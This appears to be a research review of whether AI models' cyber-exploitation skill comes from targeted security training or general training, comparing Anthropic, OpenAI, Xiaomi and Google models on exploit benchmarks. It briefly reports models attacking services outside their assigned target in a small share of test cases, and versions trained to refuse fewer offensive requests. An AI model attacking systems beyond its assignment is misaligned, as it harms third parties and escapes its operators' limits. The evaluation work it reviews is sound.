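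The team removed the test machines' passwords, file names and other details from the training material, so the model could not have memorised the answers. It succeeded in every attempt on the ten machines whose type of weakness it had practised, but in only two attempts out of ten on the one type the team deliberately withheld from training. The skill carried over to new examples of a familiar weakness but hardly to an unfamiliar one. However, a single withheld type is limited evidence.

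Further training also made the model worse on new machines, even as it kept succeeding on the ones it practised on. The largest drop, from 90% to 75% success on unseen practice machines, came when the team added a bonus for finishing in fewer rounds. This was apparently because the model had learned to try familiar tricks before looking for evidence that they would work.

*CyberFactory* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used only supervised fine-tuning to train a much larger model, the 397-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5, on real flaws from public records. With an hour per task, the model's score on CyberGym, which tests the ability to trigger flaws, rose from 29.6% to 58.1%, ahead of Kimi K2.7, a general open-weight model more than twice its size. CyberGym takes its flaws from OSS-Fuzz, which also supplied part of the training material, so the test was similar to the training. The training also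 covered patching, but the team left a rigorous test of patching for later work, so it is not yet known how much the model improved at fixing flaws.

Small groups can also get such results. An independent team of seven (Li, W and colleagues, 2026, *Feyospace-v1*) trained three open-weight models and reported average improvements of 23.76% on CyberGym and 10.49% on puzzles.

Xiaomi's models are the most direct published example of a developer building security skill into a general model. Security made up 4% of the tasks in their main round of reinforcement learning, next to programming (68%), design, tool use and other work. All the security tasks were of one kind, in which the model had to trigger a known flaw. For the larger model, Pro, which has about a trillion parameters, the whole round cost $2.6 million. The smaller one, Flash, has 310 billion. *MiMo-V2.6* compares both with the previous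 version of Pro:

| Test | What it measures | Previous Pro | New Flash | New Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Triggering a known flaw | 40.0 | 95.1 | 94.0 |
| ExploitBench | Progress from a flaw towards control | 16.6 | 25.3 | 47.9 |
| ExploitGym | Complete exploits | 0.2 | 6.0 | 17.8 |
| DeepSWE | Ordinary programming | 19.0 | 67.9 | 71.9 |

Flash matches Pro at triggering flaws, which both models practised, but scores a third as much at complete exploits, which neither practised. Practice seems to have brought both models near the top of the scale for triggering flaws, while their ability at later steps depended more on their general strength. However, the table can't show how much of the improvement came from the security tasks, because Xiaomi changed much else between versions, as the programming scores show. Xiaomi also corrected faulty tasks in CyberGym, so its scores there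 aren't comparable with those of Yang and colleagues.

A smaller experiment by Xiaomi better isolates the effect of security training. A 9-billion-parameter model scored 5.7% on an internal test of triggering flaws, and 31.3% after imitating Xiaomi's models on a mixture of tasks. Reinforcement learning on only about 1,000 security tasks, with no other tasks included, then raised the score to 47.0%. That last gain must come from the security training, although the test tasks were of the same kind as the training tasks.

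None of these experiments shows that training makes a model better at attacking real targets, since puzzles and CyberGym tasks leave out too much of a real attack. The results also may not hold for frontier models. A small model starts from a low score and can learn from a stronger model's runs, while the best model has no stronger one to imitate and, like gpt-oss-120b, has already had a lot of general training. OpenAI did train a frontier model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, for exploitation, but before-and-after scores for a finished product don't isolate the cause as well as Xiaomi's small experiment does. The best evidence would come from comparing two copies of a frontier model that differed only in whether their training included security tasks, and nobody has published such a comparison.

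### Does training create the skill or bring it out?

A higher score after training can mean that the model has learned something new, or that it now does more reliably what it could already do occasionally. Suppose a model solves a puzzle in 1% of attempts before training and 50% afterwards. The training has made it far more useful, but the untrained model could solve the puzzle too. Given 300 attempts, it would have a 95% chance of solving it at least once.

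Researchers can test whether training created a skill or brought out an existing one by giving the trained and untrained versions many attempts at each problem and counting the problems that each solves at least once. If the untrained version catches up with more attempts, training brought out an existing skill. If the trained version stays ahead however many attempts both get, training probably created the skill.

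*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) applied this test in mathematics. The trained models did better when each had only a few attempts, but the untrained ones overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. Training had made the models more reliable but narrowed the range of problems they could solve. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues instead that reinforcement learning improves simple steps the model can already perform, until it can combine them into chains it could not complete before.

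The two positions are closer than they look. A model that gets each of ten independent steps right 30% of the time will complete the whole task about six times in a million attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 90%, it will complete the task 35% of the time. A researcher who allows a few hundred attempts would call this a new skill, while one who allows a few million would find that the model already had it before training. Exploits often take many steps, so in security the answer may depend heavily on how many attempts the researcher allows.

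The security experiments mostly suggest that training brings out ability a model already has. At first, the model that Muzsai and colleagues trained often wrote working code but then made up an answer instead of running it. Much of the early improvement came from learning to use the tool and format the answer, although the share of correct solutions also rose gradually from 10% to 30% over the whole of training. Yang and colleagues gave GLM 5.2, the model whose runs they used for training, written instructions for analysing flaws systematically. It then scored 46.5% with 15 minutes per task, compared with 43.3% with an hour per task and no such instructions. GLM could evidently carry out the procedure but rarely did so unless told to.

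Knowledge from pretraining also seems to limit what this training can achieve. Normann and colleagues withheld one type of weakness from training, and their trained model usually recognised it but couldn't complete the attack. Gemma 4 31B, a larger general model from Google, succeeded in all ten attempts without any security training from the team.

Imitation can give a student model new knowledge, because a stronger model's runs can contain things the student doesn't know. Yet the 32-billion-parameter model that Zhuo and colleagues trained scored 31.9%, slightly ahead of its two teachers, which scored 30.3% and 24.5%. The teachers had seen hints from published solutions to some of the practice puzzles, and the team kept only their successful runs, so the student learned from better work than the teachers usually produced. That could have taught it something new or only better habits.

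Researchers could settle more of this by running the many-attempts test on security tasks before and after training. An easier check would be to give the untrained Qwen 3.5 the same written instructions that helped GLM. If it then scored close to 58%, the training had mostly taught it a habit. There is already a hint of unused ability in gpt-oss-120b, which Wallace and colleagues estimated by extrapolation would solve 75% of their professional puzzles with 367 attempts at each.

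Choosing what to train on gives a developer more control over a model's cyber skill if training mostly creates that skill than if it mostly brings out skill the model already has. If training mostly creates it, a model that has never practised security tasks will largely lack it. If training mostly brings it out, a few hundred examples may be enough, and anyone can train an open-weight model on them.

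## How much of it appears without being trained for?

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Carlini and colleagues attributed its security skills to general improvements rather than explicit training. If they are right, a developer who is only trying to make a model better at programming can end up with one that can also break into browsers.

A developer could truthfully make this claim even if the training included some security exercises for another reason, such as teaching the model to write safer code. DeepLearning.AI, an education company, reported in *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* that Anthropic had not trained the model on security-related tasks at all, which is a broader claim than Carlini and colleagues made.

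### The dispute over Mythos Preview

Beren Millidge, a researcher who trains AI models, offered a different explanation soon after the announcement. He suspected that Mythos Preview was the first model to get serious reinforcement learning on attacking and defending software, and that this training produced most of the jump. He called the idea highly speculative and said he had no inside information.

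Millidge's main evidence is the pattern of the scores. Mythos Preview improved enormously on security, substantially on ordinary programming and less on most other subjects. He expects a bigger model to be modestly better at everything, so he suspects targeted training when a model suddenly becomes much better at one thing. He suspected the same after a jump on an unrelated test of working with very long texts. He also thinks Anthropic had what it needed for such training in hacking, because it already had software for training coding agents and could easily have turned the hacking exercises it built to check its models for danger into training tasks. He has no direct evidence of what Anthropic trained on, so his case rests on a general view of how models improve.

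Claude Opus 4.6 exploited 15 of the flaws in ExploitGym and Mythos Preview exploited 157, but how sudden the jump looks depends on the test. Cheng and colleagues also tested models on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. They added up how much each model could steal, in simulation, from 12 contracts with flaws that attackers had exploited in 2026. Mythos Preview took $35 million, about $15 million more than the next-best model. But the total had been doubling every 1.1 months among models before Claude Opus 4.5, and every 0.7 months since. The acceleration therefore seems to have begun before Mythos Preview, which weakens the case that a new kind of training arrived with it. But with only 12 contracts, one rich contract can change the total a lot. The UK's AI Security Institute likewise called Mythos Preview a step up in a field that was already improving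 rapidly.

Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and treated finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills. It judged the jump in exploitation to be real, placing Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, but found the practical gain in discovery unclear. Training on attacks could produce that pattern, but general progress could too, because an exploit takes many steps and one weak step can spoil the attempt.

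Some of the exploits are hard to explain as recall of published work. For one flaw in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, the publicly known exploits worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview built one that worked almost every time. Seunghyun Lee, who co-wrote ExploitBench, had discussed the same approach with the author of a public exploit, and they dismissed it as too complex. Cheng and colleagues report that no public information on the technique existed. This is evidence against memorisation, but the model could have found the technique through general reasoning or through practice on other exploits, so it doesn't settle the disagreement between Anthropic and Millidge.

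Millidge also predicted that other developers could reach a similar level within a year by training on attacks. Xiaomi's larger model scored 17.8% on ExploitGym, about the same as Mythos Preview's 17.5% (157 successes) in May, though the time limits may have differed. This fits his prediction, but it doesn't prove that the security practice was responsible, because Xiaomi changed too much else, and it doesn't show what Anthropic did.

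### Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5

Better evidence comes from Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic says it deliberately did not train on cyber tasks. When Opus 5 was released in July 2026, Anthropic said the same of Claude Opus 4.8, which had come out eight weeks earlier. Mythos 5 was released between the two. Anthropic tested all three models with their safeguards off. The last column below shows Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 as a share of Mythos 5's gain over Opus 4.8.

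| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with any finding | 61.5% (38.5% in the July card) | 79.4% | 80.0% | 97% |
| OSS-Fuzz, full exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| Firefox 147, full exploits | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 55% |
| ExploitBench, full exploits in 410 runs | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| CyScenarioBench, challenges completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |

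Anthropic has published two figures for Opus 4.8 on the first line. The June system card for Mythos 5 gives 61.5%, both in the text and under the chart, while the July card for Opus 5 gives 38.5%. The two add up to 100, so the July figure is probably the share of targets on which Opus 4.8 found nothing. If so, discovery improved by about 18 percentage points from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, which is less than the doubling implied by the July card.

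Opus 5 was almost level with Mythos 5 at finding flaws but well behind at exploiting them. In the Firefox test, Opus 5 gained at least partial control of the program in 87.2% of attempts, close to the 90.0% for Mythos 5. Among the attempts that got that far, Opus 4.8 went on to a full exploit in 13%, Opus 5 in 60% and Mythos 5 in 98%. Because the test gives the model the crashes at the start, partial control is better described as an early stage of exploitation, although Anthropic cites the partial results as a sign that Opus 5 finds flaws nearly as well as Mythos 5.

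The near-tie in discovery may also reflect the limits of OSS-Fuzz. Anthropic's next model, Mythos 5.1, produced 17 full exploits on the test, up from 13, yet found something on only 78.7% of targets. Three models of different strength have now scored around 80%, which suggests that the remaining targets are very hard or that the test can no longer separate good models. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has seen much larger differences in its own work. According to Help Net Security, one of its engineers told Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the discovery results of Mythos 5.1 across their scanning campaigns. This is a customer's comment in a product launch, but it comes from a real search of a large program.

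Opus 5 lagged in exploitation but improved quickly. Full exploits rose from 2 to 99 on ExploitBench and from 22 to 131 out of 250 attempts on Firefox 147. If Anthropic's statement is accurate, these gains came without any targeted training.

The step-by-step scores on ExploitBench help explain how that can happen. Opus 4.8 captured 5.56 of the 16 flags on average and Opus 5 captured 10.14, with prompts to keep trying. The average less than doubled, while the number of complete exploits rose about fiftyfold. A model can capture the last flags only if every earlier step works. It can therefore improve for a long time with almost no complete exploits and then suddenly produce many.

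This weakens Millidge's main argument. By his reasoning, the huge rise in Opus 5's exploitation skill would mean that Anthropic had trained the model specifically for it, which Anthropic says it did not do. Opus 5 scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, where Mythos Preview had averaged 9.90 flags. It remained behind on Firefox 147, with full exploits in 52.4% of attempts compared with 70.8%, and on OSS-Fuzz, with 4 full exploits compared with 12. General training can therefore apparently produce much of the skill that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview in April. This does not show that Mythos Preview gained its skill that way, and the argument still relies on Anthropic's word about how it trained Opus 5.

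### Why the UK's tests show almost no gap

Anthropic describes Opus 5 as "substantially behind" Mythos 5 at exploitation. The UK institute tested an early version of Opus 5 on its simulated networks and concluded that it performed similarly to both Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview.

On The Last Ones, the imitation company network, Opus 5 completed the whole attack in 8 of 10 attempts. Mythos 5 completed it in 6 of 10 in June, but with so few attempts the difference could easily be due to chance. On Doing Life, the network with basic defences, Opus 5 got one step further than any other model, but it was less consistent in the later stages and completed fewer steps on average than the two Mythos models. On Cooling Tower, the industrial range, it averaged more steps than Mythos 5 but fewer than Mythos Preview, which is still the only model to have finished it.

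The institute and Anthropic were largely testing different skills. An intruder on the institute's networks has to notice common weaknesses such as reused passwords, choose between them and keep track of a long operation, but seldom has to write a new exploit against a well-protected browser. Opus 5 trails Mythos 5 mainly in writing such exploits, so tests on these networks show little of Mythos 5's advantage. In *Claude Opus 5*, a review of the system card, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that Opus 5 is in the same class as Mythos, but understands how the institute's tests led to its conclusion.

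CyScenarioBench complicates this explanation, because it also tests long operations across networks and Mythos 5 did clearly better on it. The benchmark's monitoring reacts to the intruder, so Mythos 5 may be better at operating when defenses respond. But there are only nine challenges, and a few of them could account for the gap.

The institute judged that all three models can attack a small, weakly defended network once they have access to it, so leaving cyber tasks out of Opus 5's training seems to have made little difference to the owners of such networks. The omission may matter more to the makers of browsers and operating systems, because attackers can't usually break into those products with a reused password.

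### What else differs between the models

The remaining gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 may not be an effect of security training. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied, in the training and cyber sections of Mythos 5's system card, that the model had such training. If Mythos 5 had none either, the whole gap must come from something else.

The obvious possible explanation is model size, which Mowshowitz suspects matters a great deal because a bigger model may gain more on the hardest, most complex tasks than on everyday ones. Anthropic sells Opus 5 at half the price of Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. This suggests that Opus 5 is smaller, although price is a poor measure of size. Mowshowitz also points out that Opus 5 does well on ExploitGym with a two-hour limit but falls behind when both models have six hours. A larger model might use the extra time better, but so might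 a model trained on long exploits.

Opus 5 produces far fewer working exploits than Mythos 5, but general weakness doesn't explain the gap well, because Opus 5 matches Mythos 5 in much other difficult programming. On the harder version of a task to speed up code for training AI, Opus 5 reached a speedup of 14.19 times and Mythos 5 reached 8.36. On a compiler-writing task, Mythos 5 passed 85.3% of the complex tests and Opus 5 passed 80.9%. Anthropic considers the two models comparable in AI research overall. Mythos 5 may have been trained to write exploits, but the gap could also arise if exploitation depends more on model size than other programming does.

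It is also unclear how much security material Opus 5 has seen, since public code collections contain so much of it. Anthropic says it cleaned and filtered the data, including by removing duplicates and sorting by content, but its description doesn't mention removing security writing. Fixing ordinary bugs can also give a model practice in security work. In one of Anthropic's examples, Opus 5 traced a real bug in an open-source package manager to its cause and fixed a case that the community's patch had missed. Searching for an incomplete security fix is very similar work.

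Opus 5 may also have acquired some of the skill from other models. Anthropic trained it partly on text generated by other models but hasn't said which ones. If a Mythos model wrote some of that text, Opus 5 could have learned useful habits, such as reasoning carefully about memory, from that model's solutions to ordinary programming problems. Part of Opus 5's by-product capability might then come indirectly from the Mythos model's security training. There is no public evidence that this happened, but a list of Opus 5's own training tasks wouldn't be enough to rule it out.

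### What Anthropic has said about each model

Anthropic's statements about cyber training vary from model to model, and they have followed a pattern since the summer.

| Model | What Anthropic has said about cyber training |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Not explicitly trained for its security skills |
| Opus 4.8 (May) | Cyber tasks intentionally avoided, as stated in July |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June) | Nothing either way in the training and cyber sections of the system card |
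| Sonnet 5 (summer) | Skill probably from general ability, not targeted training |
| Opus 5 (July) | Cyber tasks intentionally avoided |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September) | Nothing either way in the training section or the capability results |

Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* reports no meaningful change in the training summary for the next pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. In earlier cards, that summary was a general description of data sources and post-training.

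Anthropic says it did not specifically train the Opus and Sonnet models for cyber capability. It sells these models to the public with lighter cyber safeguards. It has not repeated its April statement in the parts of the Mythos cards where a reader would expect it. Anthropic may have begun training the Mythos line on security tasks after April, or it may simply have seen no reason to discuss the matter, since it advertises Mythos for security work and restricts access anyway.

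Even the statements for the other models differ in strength. In the Sonnet 5 card, Anthropic said only where the model's skill "likely" came from, while in the Opus 5 card it added that it had not deliberately trained the model on cybersecurity tasks. The added statement concerns Anthropic's own training decisions, which it should be able to document. The origin of a skill is a causal judgement, and the word "likely" suggests that Anthropic isn't certain of it. The summary and training section of Anthropic's May card for Opus 4.8 don't mention withholding, so the public learned of that decision mainly through the announcement of the model's successor.

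By November, the gap between the Mythos and Opus lines had narrowed. On Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery test, in which a model searches for 1,829 already published flaws, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and Opus 5.5 found 81.3%. Since Mythos 5.2 found 14.4% more than Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 must have slightly outperformed Mythos 5.1. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) mentions a footnote in which Anthropic puts Mythos 5.2 roughly level with Opus 5.5 on its other cyber tests. These results would be strong evidence for the by-product account if Anthropic kept cyber tasks out of Opus 5.5's training, but much weaker evidence otherwise.

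### Checking a claim about training

An outsider with only the finished model can check very little. Millidge's method of inferring training from scores is unreliable, as the Opus 5 results suggest. Trained skills tend to concentrate on the kinds of task a model has practised, so a more careful tester could compare the model's performance on flaws that resemble common training material with its performance on equally difficult flaws of an unfamiliar type. A large difference would hint at targeted practice. However, the common types also appear most often in public code and security writing, so a model could show the same difference without having practised any security tasks.

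Training records would be much better evidence, and Anthropic evidently keeps them. Its Mythos 5 card compares how often the model reasoned about being graded in different groups of coding environments, the simulated settings in which a model is trained. The card also reports that a technical error affected a small fraction of training episodes. An early version of Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview lists sections on evaluating environments and monitoring training data. If Anthropic can count episodes by type, it should be able to list the environments it used.

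Judging by the access they described, the evaluators who tested Mythos 5 before release did not have that kind of information. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, ran 38 of its hardest software tasks on the model through Anthropic's API. METR also had background information on earlier models and "a small amount" of further information from the company. This helped somewhat with METR's question, whether the model could automate AI research, but it would not have been enough to establish which tasks the model had been trained on.

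Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that six METR staff would get closer access, similar to an employee's, and that the company could require narrow redactions but could not veto their reports. In November, METR estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by about 1.9 times. Mowshowitz says this estimate refers to an internal model. Evaluators with this access could also check a claim about cyber training if their access includes the training records and they have time to search them.

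Evaluators would need the full list of reinforcement learning environments and fine-tuning datasets, with samples from each, because a name such as "debugging" could cover a security exercise. They would also need to know which models generated the synthetic data and what those models were trained on. To check that Anthropic "intentionally" avoided something, they would need evidence of the decision, such as an instruction to the training team or a record of removed tasks. These checks depend on agreeing beforehand what counts as a cyber task. A task that rewards causing a crash is close to those Xiaomi used for security training, but one that rewards fixing a crash is harder to classify. Evaluators could avoid some of the argument by publishing the number of tasks under both a narrow and a broad definition.

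Records can show which tasks a model was trained on, but not how much difference they made. Training two copies of a frontier model to measure that would be very expensive, but comparing saved versions of a single model would be cheaper. Anthropic already keeps snapshots from various points in training and tests several of them for dangerous abilities. It could run ExploitBench on the snapshots of Mythos Preview and publish the scores with a list of what the model was being trained on at each stage. If exploitation scores rose sharply while the model was being trained only on ordinary programming, that would strongly support Anthropic's April statement. If the rise began when security tasks were added to the training, Millidge's guess would be much more plausible.

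## What have developers said they built in?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each said that they deliberately trained a model on security tasks. Anthropic and OpenAI did this in general models that anyone could use, and OpenAI and Google made separate versions for approved defenders. Developers who sell to security teams have a reason to make such training sound more effective than it was. The useful evidence is how much better each model performed than a similar one without the training, and whether the training made it more skilled or only more willing to do security tasks.

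### Claude Sonnet 4.5

In 2025 Anthropic decided to improve its model's security skills for defenders deliberately rather than rely on general progress. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, it had a small research team work on making the model better at finding vulnerabilities in code, patching them, and testing simulated networks for weaknesses. The team did not work on advanced exploitation or malware. The improvements went into Anthropic's ordinary model, so every customer received them.

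Anthropic reported that Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% of 37 Cybench puzzles within ten attempts, up from 35.9% for Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025. Sonnet 4.5 solved more puzzles with one attempt than Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's frontier model from two months earlier, solved with ten. On CyberGym, Sonnet 4.5 triggered 28.9% of the flaws on a budget of $2 each, and 66.7% when allowed 30 attempts at about $45 per flaw. It also found previously unknown flaws in 5% of the targets, compared with about 2% for Sonnet 4.

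The patching results were much weaker. Anthropic had Claude compare Sonnet 4.5's patches with human-written ones, and Claude judged 15% of Sonnet 4.5's patches equivalent. The true success rate may be higher, since a flaw often has several correct fixes. Anthropic gave no score for an earlier model, so it is unclear whether the training improved patching.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement in finding flaws came from the team's work. Sonnet 4.5 was better at programming than its predecessors, and Anthropic didn't publish scores for a version without the security training. The company wrote that Claude develops security skills as it improves generally.

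The team chose to train skills that already blurred the boundary between defense and offense. To test a network for weaknesses, a model has to explore it, guess which machines are badly configured and try to get in, just as an intruder would. The attackers in the 2025 spying campaign, who almost certainly used an older Claude model, mainly needed this sort of skill, and Anthropic's list of exclusions would not have kept it out of Sonnet 4.5. One customer, the security company CrowdStrike, praised the model's ability to invent attack scenarios, which helps its staff study how attackers work but could also help attackers.

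Leaving out advanced exploitation was a more meaningful restriction, and Sonnet 4.5 still failed the hardest challenges. However, general models were weak at exploitation anyway, and according to Anthropic, Opus 5 was writing full browser exploits by July 2026 without any security training. Leaving exploitation out of the exercises therefore limits a model only until it learns the skill from general training.

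### OpenAI's general coding models

In December 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5.2-Codex, a programming model that it said had stronger security skills than any of its earlier models. *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) then described that model's successor as the first that OpenAI had directly trained to identify vulnerabilities, so the security skills of GPT-5.2-Codex were presumably a by-product of other training.

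GPT-5.3-Codex was also the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. This was a precaution. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model passed all of the company's internal warning levels, so OpenAI could not rule out that it had reached the threshold. OpenAI and Irregular, the security company behind CyScenarioBench, both compared it with GPT-5.2-Codex:

| Test | Run by | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
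|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag puzzles, as announced | OpenAI | 67.4% | 77.6% |
| CVE-Bench: attacking web applications | OpenAI | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber range: 15 simulated operations | OpenAI | 53% | 80% |
| Network attacks | Irregular | 68% | 86% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | Irregular | 75% | 72% |
| Avoiding detection | Irregular | 52% | 53% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0: ordinary command-line work | OpenAI | 64.0% | 77.3% |

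The announced improvement on puzzles may not mean that the new model can solve more of them. In the system card, OpenAI reported no material change on professional puzzles when it gave each model 12 attempts. If the announcement counted single attempts, the new model may only have become more reliable.

GPT-5.3-Codex improved most at attacks across a network. It improved little or not at all at finding and exploiting individual flaws, which is closer to what OpenAI said it had trained the model to do. One explanation is that the model had simply become better at long stretches of command-line work, as its Terminal-Bench score suggests. In one of OpenAI's simulations, for example, the model had to keep control of a machine over an unreliable connection. The attack was fairly simple but took a lot of trial and error, and no earlier OpenAI model had managed it.

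Irregular's *Model Evaluation* rated GPT-5.3-Codex "materially similar" overall to the two GPT-5.2 models and reported that GPT-5.3-Codex completed none of the CyScenarioBench scenarios. Irregular ran it with OpenAI's command-line program and the older models with different software, so small differences between their scores mean little. The direct training may still have worked, because none of OpenAI's three main security tests measures how well a model searches a large codebase. On CVE-Bench, OpenAI withheld the source code, so the model had to probe each application from outside.

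### From GPT-5.4-Cyber to GPT-5.6-Cyber

Starting with GPT-5.2, OpenAI trained its general models to handle risky security requests more cautiously. In April 2026 it began offering vetted defenders separate versions that refuse less. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 with further training. OpenAI said this version could also analyse compiled programs without their source code, which defenders need to do when they study malware. OpenAI published no scores, so it is unclear whether the training taught the model a new skill or only stopped it from refusing to use one it already had.

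OpenAI was clearer about the first GPT-5.5-Cyber, which it released as a preview in May. It trained this version mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be much more skilled than GPT-5.5, according to *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). In one example, GPT-5.5 with approved access wrote an exploit for a published flaw and tested it on a local copy of the software. GPT-5.5 would not use the exploit on a live website, but GPT-5.5-Cyber would.

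In June, OpenAI replaced the preview with a full version that it described as both more permissive and more capable. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) compares it with the ordinary model on three tests:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: triggering known flaws | 81.8% | 85.6% | 5% |
| SEC-bench Pro: finding flaws and proving they are real | 63.1% | 69.8% | 11% |
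| ExploitGym: complete exploits | 25.95% | 39.5% | 52% |

The gain is largest on ExploitGym, the test closest to a real attack, although OpenAI promoted the model mainly for finding and patching flaws. GPT-5.5 had less room to improve on CyberGym, where the new version eliminated about a fifth of GPT-5.5's failures. Part of the gain on ExploitGym may also come from the new version refusing fewer tasks, since a model scores nothing on a task it refuses. GPT-5.4 had refused some of the tasks even without outside filters, and OpenAI did not report how many GPT-5.5 refused.

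OpenAI openly trained GPT-5.6-Cyber, released in August, for attack skills. It started with its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and trained it to find zero-days, develop exploit chains and refuse fewer requests. On OpenAI's set of advanced security requests, GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with 95.0%, while Sol complied with no more than 2.0%, even for approved "Blue" users. Security researchers had complained about refusals by GPT-5.5-Cyber, which complied with 57.3%.

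The gains in skill were mixed. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber beat both Sol and GPT-5.5-Cyber on ExploitGym. It also beat Sol on an internal test of finding the most serious new flaw in the current release of an open-source program. But it did worse than Sol on another internal test, which rewards finding serious flaws, proving them and writing them up well. OpenAI thinks this was because GPT-5.6-Cyber's reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed. Maintainers rely on those reports to understand and fix flaws, so the specialised model was weaker at a part of the job that mainly helps defence.

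Sol also scored higher than GPT-5.6-Cyber on ExploitBench at the standard limit of 300 turns. The gap narrowed when OpenAI doubled the limit, so the limit may have held GPT-5.6-Cyber back somewhat. ExploitBench leaves more defences on than ExploitGym and gives the model less information about the flaw, so the specialised training apparently helped less on the harder task. GPT-5.6-Cyber also generally used more tokens than Sol, which may partly explain its wins elsewhere.

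OpenAI then used GPT-5.6-Cyber on real software. It found two previously unknown flaws in Chrome's V8 engine that an attacker could combine to corrupt memory and escape the engine's sandbox, and Google fixed the vulnerability that OpenAI reported. The model also found at least five vulnerabilities in a mobile operating system, three critical ones in a popular database and, in an operating system kernel, more than 400 that could give an attacker higher privileges. OpenAI didn't publish a search of the same software by Sol, so these finds can't show what the specialised training added. OpenAI concluded that the model had improved on some of the tasks it was trained for, but not enough to move from High to Critical.

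### GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI built the next version, GPT-6 Cyber, from GPT-6 Astra and released it in November. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained it to find vulnerabilities, test how attackers could exploit them and help develop fixes. The model scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, up from 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. These scores aren't comparable with the 39.5% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.5-Cyber in June, because by August the company had rebuilt its version of the test in a more secure environment.

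Astra is the better comparison for measuring what specialisation added. In a new test of web applications without source code, GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3% of the vulnerabilities and Astra found 32.0%, a relative gain of about a quarter. The difference was much larger on RemoteExploitBench, which uses known flaws in common business software such as GitLab and PostgreSQL. IT-Administrator's *OpenAI schickt GPT-6 Cyber auf Bug-Jagd* reported that GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of those tasks, while Astra, with "Blue" access, refused every one. Astra's refusals show how permissive it is but don't measure its skill.

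OpenAI has said that GPT-6 Cyber outperforms Astra on most security tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. This is the right kind of comparison, but it is imperfect because the tasks Astra doesn't refuse are probably the milder ones, and GPT-6 Cyber's advantage could be larger or smaller on the rest.

Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber to Detect and Patch Software Vulnerabilities* reported that GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and produced 948 working exploits, while GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 166 with the same testing system. Sol is an unspecialised model from the previous generation, so the nearly sixfold increase combines the effects of a newer generation and of specialisation. Astra's score on the same task would separate the two, but the coverage doesn't give one.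 It also gives no Astra result for the 81 new high-severity flaws that GPT-6 Cyber found in Firefox, which Mozilla had already hardened with several generations of AI models.

OpenAI also trained this version to stay within its assignment, partly with a simulation based on the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI then tested the model on a version of ExploitGym that placed easily attacked services next to the real target. Without special instructions, GPT-6 Cyber left those services alone in 99.93% of cases, up from 94.49% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. The score may be high partly because the test resembled the training. This restraint keeps a model from attacking other systems during authorised work, but it can't protect a target chosen by a dishonest user.

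### Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber

Popa and Flynn (2026) explain in *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* that Google started with Gemini 3.5 Flash, a smaller general model that is fast and cheap, and trained it further to find, validate and patch vulnerabilities. They credit the model's ability to Google's records of real flaws, including a database of more than 700,000 open-source vulnerabilities and over ten years of results from OSS-Fuzz. Google also taught the model to use standard security tools and to work for hours on projects as large as Chromium, the open-source code behind Chrome.

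The model works inside CodeMender, Google's agent for finding and fixing flaws, which calls it several times and combines the results in one report. Google chose a small model partly because searching a large program means covering many paths through the code, and a cheap model can try more of them. On CyberGym, CodeMender could call the model up to five times per answer, and Google compared the result with scores competitors had published for larger models. This comparison tests Google's whole system, so it doesn't fairly measure what the training added to Flash.

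The test on V8 is more informative because each model got the same fixed number of calls. Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber found 55 distinct confirmed issues, compared with 47 for ordinary 3.5 Flash and 36 for Claude Opus 4.6. The other two models missed ten of the issues it found. Google gave no margin of error for the gain of eight issues (17%) over Flash. Popa and Flynn also report significant gains over Flash in scans of new changes to Chrome and on a set of very hard flaws compiled by another Google team. The flaws in the Chrome test were not public, so none of the models could have learned the answers in training.

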